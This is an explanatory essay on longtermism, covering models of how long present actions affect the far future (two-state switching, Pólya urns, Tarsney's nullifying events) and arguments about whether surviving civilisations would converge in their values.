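More persistent arrangements tend to be less contingent. An arrangement that every society would want is likely to last, but somebody would probably have introduced it anyway. An arrangement that only one group would have chosen is more contingent, but later people have more reason to abandon it. It can be both highly contingent and highly persistent only if something keeps it in place, such as a rule against amendment, or if it shapes the values of the people who could replace it. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore makes stickiness the first condition for a trajectory change.

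### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How much of ordinary life should change if Beckstead is right depends on how many actions pass such a test. Greaves and Tarsney separate two positions. Minimal longtermism is the claim that, for the sake of the far future, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism goes further in three ways:

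- There are many different ways to greatly improve the expected value of the far future, and reducing technological risks is only the clearest.
- Effects on the far future are the main thing that makes one option better than another in nearly all decisions that people face.
- Both claims would remain true for decades, even if the world devoted more than half of its income to improving the far future.

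Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument, which multiplies a small reduction in risk by an enormous future, supports only the minimal position. Beckstead's claim that there are other ways to make a lasting difference belongs to the first part of the expansive position. Someone could accept this claim and still deny that the far future should decide everyday choices.

Apart from reducing technological risks, they find two projects especially promising. One is patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money for a long time so that future philanthropists have more to spend. The other is settling space, where starting sooner matters because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. They are less convinced by faster economic growth. If welfare on Earth eventually reaches a limit, growth mainly brings people to that limit sooner, which makes it an advancement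 in Ord's terms. They remain very uncertain about lasting improvements to values and institutions, which are the main hope of those who think the future varies by degrees.

They also show that the standard argument is compatible with very different levels of spending. Suppose the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending on it. If an extra dollar spent on risk now does ten times as much good as giving it to people who live on $500 a year, the best level of spending is slightly under 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave each person roughly $3,570 a year.

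Greaves and Tarsney think there are reasonable grounds for either ratio, since estimates of the future population that a catastrophe would prevent differ by tens of orders of magnitude. They don't choose between minimal and expansive longtermism, and say that they themselves often lean in different directions. They focus on whether an action does more good than the best ways of helping people today, not on whether it is the best way to help the far future. Many kinds of lasting improvement could therefore pass their test even if a donor free to fund anything should start with existential risk.

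## The view that everything except extinction washes out

A constitution that nobody can amend lowers the value of a million-year future only if its effects last for a good part of that time. Persistence sceptics think that only the end of civilisation has effects that last so long, because it leaves nobody to put things right. They think the effects of wars, dictatorships, religions and reforms fade until the world is no better or worse in expectation than it would have been without them.

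### What later people can undo

The critic who asked Beckstead for examples in 2013 said that today's changes to the English language, the American political system or Islam would almost certainly be irrelevant in five thousand years, just as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt are irrelevant to us. The critic also trusted our descendants to repair any flaw they could.

Beckstead thought religion was a poor example because religions carry values, and people whose values have changed may see nothing that needs repair. The critic asked how the writings of Peter Abelard, a leading twelfth-century theologian, had influenced modern values in any way that his contemporaries could have predicted. Abelard lived only about ten lifetimes ago, and the far future could contain millions of lifetimes. Beckstead answered that if Pontius Pilate's rule helped start Christianity, it also helped bring about Islam,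 the Reformation and parts of the US Constitution, but agreed that nobody could have predicted this.

The Egyptian example is about whether effects last, while the Abelard example is mostly about whether they can be predicted, since his writings might have had large effects that nobody could have foreseen. Pilate's case suggests that unforeseeable effects can last two thousand years, but that is only 0.2% of a million years. The Egyptian example is also weaker than it looks, because we can't rerun history with a different Old Kingdom to find out whether its effects have vanished or have only become impossible to trace.

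Beckstead's point about values shows that the sceptic must assume later people will want to undo what earlier people did, as well as be able to. The view is most plausible if values also drift. People then repair whatever they dislike, and because their dislikes keep changing, no arrangement keeps the same support for long.

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad defends the milder claim that most actions have no large and lasting effect on the long-term future. He expects most options to show "rapid diminution", meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as its size increases. For example, the effects of some action might follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to ten lives saved. The chance that the action does more good than saving fifty lives is then under one in a million, and astronomically large effects are so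 improbable that they add almost nothing to its expected value.

How much very large effects add to an action's expected value depends on how fast the probability of an effect falls as its size grows. Suppose an effect worth 10 lives has a probability of one in ten, and each tenfold increase in size makes an effect ten times less likely. Effects of each size then add the same amount to the expected value. If each tenfold increase instead makes an effect a hundred times less likely, all the larger effects together add only about a ninth of what the smallest one does. Thorstad's evidence that real actions resemble the second case comes partly from studies of how long the effects of historical events have lasted.

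He allows for exceptions, and his main one is the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded. Since the 1990s it has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Rapid diminution may not apply here, because a species that avoids extinction can survive for a very long time.

Thorstad gives a cost of about $7 for each future life saved, assuming 10^13 future lives, but the inputs he lists give a much higher figure. If such an asteroid hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, removing a century's risk saves fewer than 2,000 lives in expectation, at about $42,000 each. The best global health charities do better, saving a life for several thousand dollars. With 10^16 future lives, the number in a scenario that Bostrom called conservative in 2013, the cost falls to about $42. The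 survey therefore still looks like an exception only if the future is likely to be very large.

(Thorstad uses the phrase "washing out" for something else, the cancelling of possible good effects against possible bad ones when we calculate an expected value. That could happen even if every effect lasted for ever.)

### A society that switches between two states

In a simple model, an effect can fade without anyone deciding to reverse it. Suppose a society is in either a good or a bad state, and each year it has a 1% chance of switching. Reformers put it in the good state today, when it would otherwise have been in the bad one. Let d_t be the difference this makes to the probability that the society is in the good state t years later.

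At the start, d_0 is 1. A year later, the society has a 99% chance of being in the good state if the reform happened, and a 1% chance if it didn't, so d_1 is 0.98. The same thing happens to whatever difference is left every year after that, which gives:

d_t = 0.98^t

After 100 years, the society has roughly a 57% chance of being in the good state with the reform and a 43% chance without it. After 500 years, the difference is about 0.004 percentage points. Which state the society is in still matters just as much to the people living then, but the reform barely affects it. Added up over all future years, the reform is worth about 50 years of being in the good state instead of the bad one. That is a large benefit by ordinary standards, but only 0.005% of a million years.

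The reform's effect fades even if the chances of moving in the two directions are unequal. If the chance each year of moving from bad to good is a, and the chance of moving from good to bad is b, the effect after t years is (1 − a − b)^t. If people reliably repair what is wrong, so that a is 1% and b is zero, the effect still falls below 1% within 500 years, because the society would almost certainly have reached the good state without the reform. Aimless drift also erases the effect, but it leads to a future that is good only part of the time.

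Now suppose there is a 10% chance that switching stops for good in year 50, perhaps because a government acquires the means to enforce its constitution indefinitely. By then the reform's effect has shrunk to 36%. There is a 10% chance that it stays at that level forever, so on average about 3.6 percentage points are permanent. Over a million years, that is worth about 36,000 years in the good state, more than 700 times what the reform was worth when switching could not stop.

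Even if the chance that switching stops were only one in ten thousand, the permanent part of the reform's effect would be worth about 36 years, nearly as much as all its other effects. The date also matters, because with a 10% chance that switching stops in year 500 instead of year 50, only about 0.0004 percentage points would remain.

Uncertainty about the switching rate has a similar effect. Suppose we are 90% confident that the rate is 1% a year in each direction, and 10% confident that it is a thousand times lower. At the faster rate, the difference nearly disappears within a few centuries, so almost all of the expected difference after that comes from the 10% chance that the rate is slower.

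| Years after the reform | Switching at 1% a year | 10% chance that switching stops in year 50 | 10% chance that the rate is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 43% |
| 100 | 13% | 16% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 3.6% | practically 0 |

Averaging the effects that remain under each rate shows that we should expect 9.9% of the difference to remain after 500 years. Averaging the rates instead gives about 0.9% a year, which wrongly implies that only 0.01% would remain. The slow rate is unlikely, but it accounts for about 99% of the reform's total value. Even so, the expected effect eventually disappears unless there is some chance that the rate is zero.

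So it isn't enough for the sceptic to show that most social arrangements have faded. If a hundred constitutions each lasted a century or two, that is good evidence that the usual rate of change is high, but much weaker evidence that it will stay high for the next million years. A modest chance that the rate will fall is enough to make some present differences matter to the far future.

### When early events keep their influence

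Some processes have no tendency to return, after a disturbance, to where they would have been. One example is the Pólya urn, which contains red and black balls. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The balls could stand for people with rival values, where each group wins new followers in proportion to its size.

The share of red balls settles towards a final value, and before the first draw the expected final share equals the starting share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, adding one extra red ball moves the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. If it starts with fifty of each, the extra ball moves it only from 0.500 to 0.505. The effect is permanent in both cases but about thirty times larger in the small urn. In this model, people who want to shape the future should worry about acting too late, but not about their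 work fading.

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red balls between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it starts with fifty of each, the final share will be between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time. If the value of the future depended on this share, it would vary by degrees in the way that Dichotomy rules out.

People don't copy values perfectly, but random copying errors can take a very long time to erase an early advantage. Suppose each new ball has a 1% chance of being the wrong colour. The red share then drifts towards one half in the long run, whatever the urn contained at the start, so the effect of an extra red ball eventually fades. But if the urn started with one ball of each colour, more than three-quarters of that effect would remain after a million draws.

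Tarsney (2023) mentions another process of this kind in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. A society's moral values might follow an unbiased random walk, getting one step better or one step worse with equal probability in each period. Reformers who move it from +2 to +3 can't ensure that it stays at +3, or even above +2, but they do improve its expected position by one step at every later time.

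In the economist W. Brian Arthur's model of increasing returns, early events also have permanent effects, but the end states are discrete. Two technologies compete for customers, who arrive in a random order. Half naturally prefer the first and half the second, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Once one is far enough ahead, every new customer chooses it, even those who naturally prefer its rival.

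Suppose a technology needs a lead of ten customers to win. If two technologies start level, each has an even chance. A head start of one customer raises a technology's chance to 55%, and a head start of five raises it to 75%. The contest lasts about a hundred customers on average, and once it is over, another customer makes no difference. The inferior technology can win, and if it does, nothing in the model reverses the result.

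Whether persistence scepticism is right therefore depends on which of these processes the important features of society resemble. The sceptic has in mind the two-state model with a high switching rate that never falls. Persistence scepticism is false in both the urn and Arthur's model. In the urn, a small early push slightly changes the outcome, whereas in Arthur's model it slightly changes the odds between two very different outcomes. A believer in Dichotomy could accept the second kind of effect.

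### Tarsney's model of nullifying events

Tarsney worked out how much the effects of present actions can fade over time before the case for longtermism fails. He imagines a donor who can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, yielding about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk. The second grant is meant to make it more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and Tarsney counts only its benefits after that date.

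A nullifying event is anything after that date that determines whether civilisation exists, regardless of whether it had survived until then. Some of these events are negative, such as a later war that destroys civilisation. Others are positive. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after our extinction, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. After the first event of either kind, the donor's choice makes no further difference. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). (In the two-state model, r is about 2%, the sum of the chances of switching in each direction.)

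The expected value of the grant is then:

EV = p ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the first thousand years, and v(t) is how much better things are at time t if a civilisation exists. Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. He assumed that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14.

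He then considered two kinds of future. In the first, civilisation stays on Earth for up to 500 million years and produces as much value each year as it does now. In the second, it starts spreading through space a thousand years from now at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. His results, measured in multiples of the public health grant, depend heavily on r.

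| Nullifying events per year (r) | Value if civilisation stays on Earth | Value if it settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If civilisation spreads, reducing existential risk is better than funding public health as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If civilisation stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 80 million years. Tarsney thinks this second condition is extremely demanding, since another intelligent species could plausibly evolve sooner. But that threshold depends on his low value for p. If p were 10^−10 and a future civilisation produced a hundred times as much value as ours, the grant for reducing risk would still be better even if nullifying events happened about every 170 years.

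The figures rise much more steeply in the second future because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If nullifying events become ten times rarer, effects last about ten times as long, and by then civilisation fills about a thousand times as much space. The grant is therefore worth roughly ten thousand times more. But if nullifying events happen once every 100,000 years on average, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney takes this as some reason for longtermists to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

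### How much rests on tiny probabilities

Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that the donor should allow for a range of values instead of choosing one. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand. If settlement happens, he thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events occur no more than once in a million years. These two possibilities alone make the grant for reducing risk worth at least 47 times as much as the public health grant. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that each settled star supports vast numbers of simulated minds, the grant for reducing risk is worth at least 158 billion times as much.

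As in the two-state model, nearly all of the long-run value comes from the slowest rates, but here the probabilities are far smaller. The 47-fold advantage comes almost entirely from futures with a combined probability of one in a million, and the grant has a 2 × 10^−14 chance of making a difference. Multiplying the two gives a 2 × 10^−20 chance of an enormous payoff.

Many people doubt that such chances should decide what anyone does, however large the payoff. Philosophers call the willingness to act on them "fanaticism". Tarsney doesn't settle whether fanaticism is a mistake, but stresses that other reasonable estimates are much less extreme. Someone might put p at 10^−7 and think that space settlement, very rare nullifying events and enormous numbers of minds are each more likely than not. For public health to be the better choice, that person might have to ignore probabilities as large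 as 10^−8 or more. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the probability of the most optimistic assumptions could be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that the evidence doesn't clearly refute it.

Tarsney's model supports part of persistence scepticism. An effort has a lasting effect only if the world is likely to stay changed if it succeeds and likely to stay unchanged if it fails. A charter of rights, for example, has a lasting effect only if a country that adopted it would be likely to keep it and a country that didn't would be likely to go on without one. Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction, and easier to achieve later if people fail now, so they would have a higher r.

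Suppose events that undo a reform happen once every thousand years, and events that undo the prevention of extinction happen once every 100,000 years. If civilisation stays on Earth, preventing extinction is worth a hundred times as much as a reform with equal stakes and an equal chance of success. If civilisation settles space, preventing extinction is worth about a hundred million times as much. Reforms might be cheaper or more likely to succeed, which could make up for a factor of a hundred, but hardly for a factor of a hundred million.

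But the model gives no reason to think that every reform has a high r. Tarsney suspects that the main obstacle to lasting change is ignorance. Someone who knew the exact chances of every possible result could write a book of instructions for steering civilisation, with enough new theorems and correct predictions in it to persuade powerful people to follow it. If that is right, some present actions could have very lasting effects, but we can't tell which ones. Efforts to change the world would then have low expected persistence, even though permanent change was physically possible.

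### Whether survival lasts

Preventing extinction may not have a lasting effect either. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a civilisation that escapes one disaster still has to escape all the later ones. He treats existential risks as risks of extinction and assumes that the total risk is the same in every century.

At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity would complete four centuries on average, including this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1% a century, doing so would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because a lower risk makes survival more valuable but also leaves less risk to remove.

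Thorstad uses this reasoning to revise a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefits of better protection against biological disasters. They considered a $250 billion programme that reduced the risk of such disasters by 1% of its existing level. One of their methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved, compared with the roughly $100 that Thorstad suggests as a benchmark for the best global health work. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme reduces the risk only in this century and the total risk from all sources is 20% in every century. If the total risk is instead 1% a century, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000.

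These results depend on the risk staying constant, and many longtermists expect it to fall once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that it then drops permanently to 0.01% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 200 centuries, compared with one if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the chance that the risk drops.

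A chance that switching would stop had the same effect on the value of reform in the two-state model. This is a problem for the persistence sceptic, who needs the rate of fatal disasters to become very low for the survival of civilisation to have lasting effects. But a civilisation that avoids destroying itself for a million years would have to be remarkably stable in at least some ways. The sceptic has to explain why it would still keep changing its values and institutions often enough to erase every difference people make today.

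### What the view would support

Forethought argues that persistence scepticism supports a narrower rule than Bostrom's Maxipok, the rule that people should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes. Under the narrower rule, Max-PS, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. The two rules differ because many existential catastrophes would leave a civilisation in place. If the effects of everything except the end of civilisation fade, then so do the effects of a worldwide dictatorship, however permanent it looks when it begins.

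The two rules lead to different priorities on AI. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord ranked AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, as the highest priority. Forethought argues that Max-PS wouldn't lead anyone to work on it, because AI systems that took over and killed every human would still carry on a civilisation that began with humans. Suppose a donor can lower either the risk of such a takeover by one percentage point or the risk that a disease ends civilisation altogether by a hundredth of a point. A donor following Maxipok would choose the first, and one following Max-PS would choose the second.

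Max-PS also requires the long-run average quality of a surviving civilisation to be good, because on this view nobody today can improve it. Suppose the good state in the two-state model is worth +1 a year and the bad state −1. If switching is equally likely in each direction, a surviving civilisation spends half its time in each state, and its long-run average value is zero. Tarsney raises a similar worry, and although he thinks it would be an improbable coincidence for good and bad periods to cancel exactly, he thinks the possibility deserves investigation. If the bad periods outweighed the good ones, saving civilisation would do harm.

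Forethought rejects persistence scepticism because it thinks lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as the end of civilisation. But even someone who accepts the view has to apply it consistently. A sceptic who is indifferent in the long run between human survival and replacement by machines must expect both civilisations to drift towards the same average quality. A sceptic who thinks the machine civilisation would be permanently worse has accepted that something other than the end of civilisation can have a lasting effect.

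## Whether surviving civilisations would converge

The values that people hand on would make no lasting difference if all surviving civilisations ended up alike. Bostrom suggests a hopeful version of this idea, in which many good civilisations would approach the best possible track. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures only objects that come close enough. A civilisation above some ethical threshold might keep improving until it was close to the best form of society, while one below it might decline towards a future of almost no value. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to the same end state its basin of attraction.

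Suppose the threshold lies at 30% of the best achievable value. Civilisations that start at 31% and at 95% both end up near the top, and one that starts at 29% ends up near zero. A small difference in early values then matters only close to the threshold. But if nobody knows where our civilisation starts, and every level is equally likely, raising its level by one percentage point still adds about one percentage point to the chance of a near-best future. Early values make no difference only if every starting point leads to the same outcome.

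Civilisations could become alike because people work out what is good and pursue it. They could also become alike because competition eliminates every kind of society except one, which might be a kind that nobody would have chosen.

Forethought tests the idea of a single end state by imagining a world ruled by one immortal dictator. No rival can force the dictator to change, so the future depends on what the dictator wants. All such worlds would turn out well only if every possible dictator discovered what is good and acted on it, but a dictator might discover it and not care.

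### Whether reflection leads to agreement

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, concludes that widespread, accurate and motivational moral convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. This would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good, and to care enough about it to act.

One reason to expect convergence is that some moral disagreements may rest on factual errors or faulty reasoning. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and others may have made mistakes in reasoning that they would admit if somebody pointed them out. Advanced AI could correct many errors of both kinds. It could also let each person simulate the results of millions of years of reflection.

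People already agree widely that health, wealth and freedom are good, but we can infer little about their ultimate aims from this, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss. The second would consider this nearly worthless because such minds have hardly any desires to satisfy.

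Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after the US government pressed it to do so and its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If pressure can change sincere beliefs as well as behaviour, growing agreement is weak evidence that people are discovering what is right.

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. They also picture reflection as a partly random walk. If each person's views moved entirely at random, the expected distance between two people would grow with the square root of time, so reflecting ten thousand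 times longer would make that distance a hundred times greater.

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. Suppose that at each step a person's view moves one unit in a random direction along a line, but also moves 1% of the way back towards the truth. It will typically stay within about seven units of the truth, however long the person reflects. Without the pull, it will typically be a thousand units from its starting point after a million steps. So if better arguments have even a weak tendency to win during reflection, that tendency would eventually matter more than a great deal of random wandering.

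### People who want to do whatever is right

One reason to expect surviving civilisations to tend to converge is that some people want to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone with this desire would stop working to reduce poverty if they learned that something else was more important, while someone who simply wants to reduce poverty might not. People who want the good *de dicto* therefore have a reason to share their evidence and to treat disagreement with each other as a sign that they may be mistaken.

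In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to support the hope that surviving civilisations would converge. If two rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. But in ethics the starting points include people's moral intuitions, which often differ.

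People who want the good *de dicto* will come to agree if moral evidence keeps accumulating and they don't rule out the truth at the start. Suppose one person gives a moral theory a probability of 50% and another gives it one in a million. Evidence that favours the theory by a factor of a thousand would make the first person 99.9% confident in it, but the second only 0.1% confident. Evidence that favours it by a factor of a billion would make both at least 99.9% confident.

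Whether such evidence exists depends partly on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are correct regardless of what anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, Forethought expects more agreement in belief but less willingness to act on it, because the correct view would probably seem strange and unattractive to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right necessarily motivates a person to do it. If it doesn't, the dictator can accept the correct view without acting on it. Even if it does, a dictator who likes things as they are has a reason to avoid hearing the argument for that view.

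If moral realism is false, a person's moral views might still be correct or incorrect, judged by what that person would want after ideal reflection. But people would start from different intuitions and could choose different ways of reflecting. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want to maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering, could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle questions about experiences that no human has had.

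Convergence also depends on how many people want the good *de dicto*, meaning they want whatever turns out to be good. Forethought thinks most people today care about particular things and aren't especially interested in finding out whether they should care about something else. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that years of ethical reflection would make them want to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. AI advisers wouldn't change this if people asked them only for help with the aims they already have.

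A participant in *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether goodness is a natural category that different minds would recognise, is more hopeful. The participant thinks recent language models have grasped what it means to be good instead of just mirroring human values, and takes this as evidence that great ability in every intellectual field would bring great moral ability. But language models learn from human writing, so their agreement with us, or with each other, is weak evidence that minds with different origins would agree.

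### Moral progress so far

Many societies have abandoned slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, which may suggest that people tend to move towards better values. Forethought offers explanations that wouldn't guarantee further progress. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first or win the major wars, and abolition in particular may have depended on unusual circumstances. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies that need educated workers, in which case they could lose their advantage once machines do the work.

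Much of this progress also came from people who campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Companies could design digital minds that enjoyed servitude and never complained. So even if campaigning reliably corrects injustices to people who can campaign, it could leave some of the largest future wrongs uncorrected.

A reader suggested to Moorhouse that progress could also come from a few people who care about moral truth and slowly influence everybody else. Moorhouse agreed that this could work if better views are more persuasive on average, but worried that some bad views spread more easily. The reader replied that people who pursue moral truth would still push society some way towards it, even if true ideas spread no more easily than false ones. The reader thought true ideas were unlikely to spread less easily, except perhaps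 if the truth is very complicated.

### Whether wealth makes people altruistic

Another argument for convergence doesn't require people to become any more moral than they are now. It assumes that they have quasilinear utility, which means that a person's preferences take the form:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what the person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral ends. The function f is strictly concave, so each extra dollar of self-interested spending adds less utility than the one before. The function g is roughly linear, because saving a second life matters about as much as saving the first.

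For example, let f(x) = ln(x) and g(y) = y/1,000,000. The person gains more from spending on themselves until x reaches $1 million, after which every extra dollar goes to moral ends. Someone with $100,000 gives nothing, someone with $10 million gives 90%, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9%. If the person cared a thousand times less about moral ends, the threshold would be $1 billion. People in an automated economy might be millions of times richer than we are, so even those who care only faintly about morality could spend nearly all of their money on moral ends.

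Forethought accepts that vast wealth would probably go to whichever preferences are satisfied most slowly, but sees no reason why those preferences must be moral. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Suppose the person in the example also values a dollar's worth of galaxies at two millionths of a unit. They would then spend $500,000 on ordinary comforts and everything else on galaxies, leaving nothing for moral ends. Moral ends would still get nothing if the person valued galaxies only 1% more, because all the money left after ordinary comforts goes to the strongest linear preference.

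Some self-interested desires are limited for each person but unlimited for a group. A person who wants to be the richest in the world will lose interest in more wealth once nobody else is close to having as much. But if many people have this desire, they can go on competing for ever. People who spend their fortunes on moral ends may also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

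Present-day billionaires provide a rough test. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This may understate their generosity because it leaves out what they will give when they die, but it still doesn't suggest that they have run out of things to buy for themselves.

The figure could also mean that people's moral preferences are satisfied about as quickly as their selfish ones. If U were ln x + 0.064 ln y, a person would give away 6% of their wealth however rich they were. What people valued today could then affect how they used resources even if they became a billion times richer.

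### Trade between people who still disagree

Trade could lead to similar outcomes even if people's values stayed different. In Forethought's example, most people want an ordinary kind of utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other accessible galaxy to the minority, giving both groups nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill considers some version of this the most likely route to a near-best future.

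Where trade works this well, the utilitarians' initial power makes little difference. They might get nearly all of the distant galaxies whether they began with 1% of the world's resources or 2%. But if the majority also wants every galaxy, and no way of using a galaxy satisfies both groups, trade can't help much. The utilitarians then get about the same share of the galaxies as they had of the world's resources, and doubling that share from 1% to 2% doubles the value of the future by their standards.

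Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely between groups that care about the distant future and always want more resources. There are exceptions. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. Groups with similar interests can have less to offer each other than groups with nothing in common. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may find no compromise, while either could easily trade with an environmentalist.

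Threats might do even more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care handed over resources. If suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the future's value. Suppose a unit of resources can produce a hundred times as much bad as good. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on producing good, the bad would slightly outweigh the good.

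Trade also works less well if a few people hold all the power. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that choosing a smaller group of rulers at random doesn't change the expected share of power held by people with good values, but makes that share more variable. Suppose 10% of people have good values, and trade makes the value of the future, as a fraction of its potential, equal to the square root of their share of power. If everyone has equal power, the future achieves about 32% of its potential. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a 10% chance of a perfect future and a 90% chance of a worthless one, for an average of 10%. MacAskill agreed that he had intended this argument.

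The argument depends on effective trade, because without it the two averages could be the same. In the discussion of his post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill described a case in which a single ruler would do better. Suppose a good future requires two decisions to go well, and each has an even chance. If independent groups make them, both go well a quarter of the time. If one ruler makes both, and a ruler who gets one right always gets the other right, both go well half the time. MacAskill said he felt torn about centralisation, though he started with a strong inclination against it.

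MacAskill estimates that a surviving civilisation will achieve 5–10% of the best feasible value. In *What We Owe the Future* he had put the figure below 1%, but he raised it because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade. The new estimate is an average over very different futures, so a typical future need not be 5–10% as good as the best.

A critic in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) argued that Forethought's doubts about convergence and trade also weaken the case for aiming at a near-best future. Forethought compares that aim to sailing to a small, distant island. The critic would rather improve the ship so that society reliably moves towards better waters, even if it stops somewhere very good but short of the island. If there are many such stopping places, convergence is even less likely to erase the effects of present choices, because small differences in course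 could determine which one society reaches. MacAskill's aim is close to the critic's. He wants society to reach a state from which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes, and warns against aiming at any particular ideal future.

### Competition and selection

Competition can make societies more alike even if they never come to agree. A hopeful version of this argument is that people who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so their values could gradually spread. Suppose these patient people start with a millionth of the world's wealth, and theirs grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They will own half of the world's wealth after about 1,400 years. That is quick compared with a million years, but too slow to matter if people make permanent decisions this century. Patient people can also pursue almost any goal, so the spread of patience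 may not make their other values converge.

In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that norms now drift in directions that make cultures less able to sustain themselves. For most of history, there were many small cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful customs. Today there are a few enormous cultures, rich and peaceful enough to survive their mistakes, but their norms still change quickly. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. He expects groups that keep having large families, such as the Amish, to displace the dominant culture eventually if nothing changes.

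If Hanson is right, present values may fade because they drift while selection is weak, and because selection later favours groups that resisted the drift. But a culture that is good at sustaining itself isn't necessarily a good one to live in. A group could outgrow its neighbours by preventing its daughters from doing anything except raising children. Convergence of this kind would be a reason to expect a mediocre or possibly terrible future.

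Forethought replies that future people will probably understand these pressures well enough to coordinate against them. That may be possible, but the agreement would have to cover everyone who could gain by ignoring it. If 0.1% of the population stays outside the agreement and grows 3% a year faster than the rest, it will be half of the total in about 230 years. People who want to protect their values from selection therefore need institutions that can restrain competitors for as long as the pressure lasts. An institution that did this for a million years would itself be a very persistent effect of its founders' decisions.

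Competition has a better record than these examples suggest. A reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that rivalry between companies, scientists and countries has been one of the most beneficial forces in history. MacAskill agreed, with some reservations, but doubted that competition would remain as beneficial after AGI. Liberal societies have prospered partly because they were good at scientific and economic development, and he expects that advantage to disappear once every society can develop equally well.

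### Evidence from history and biology

In *Quantitative Historical Analysis Uncovers a Single Dimension of Complexity* (2018), the historian Peter Turchin and colleagues looked for common patterns in how societies develop. They coded 51 variables for 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, and combined them into nine measures, including population, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. The measures were so closely correlated that a single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Societies with large populations, for example, usually had specialised officials and written records.

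This is good evidence that growing societies meet similar organisational problems and solve them in similar ways. It doesn't show that they end up at the same point, because societies can lie on one line and still be far apart on it. The nine measures also don't cover values, so an empire that relied on slaves could get the same score as one that had abolished slavery.

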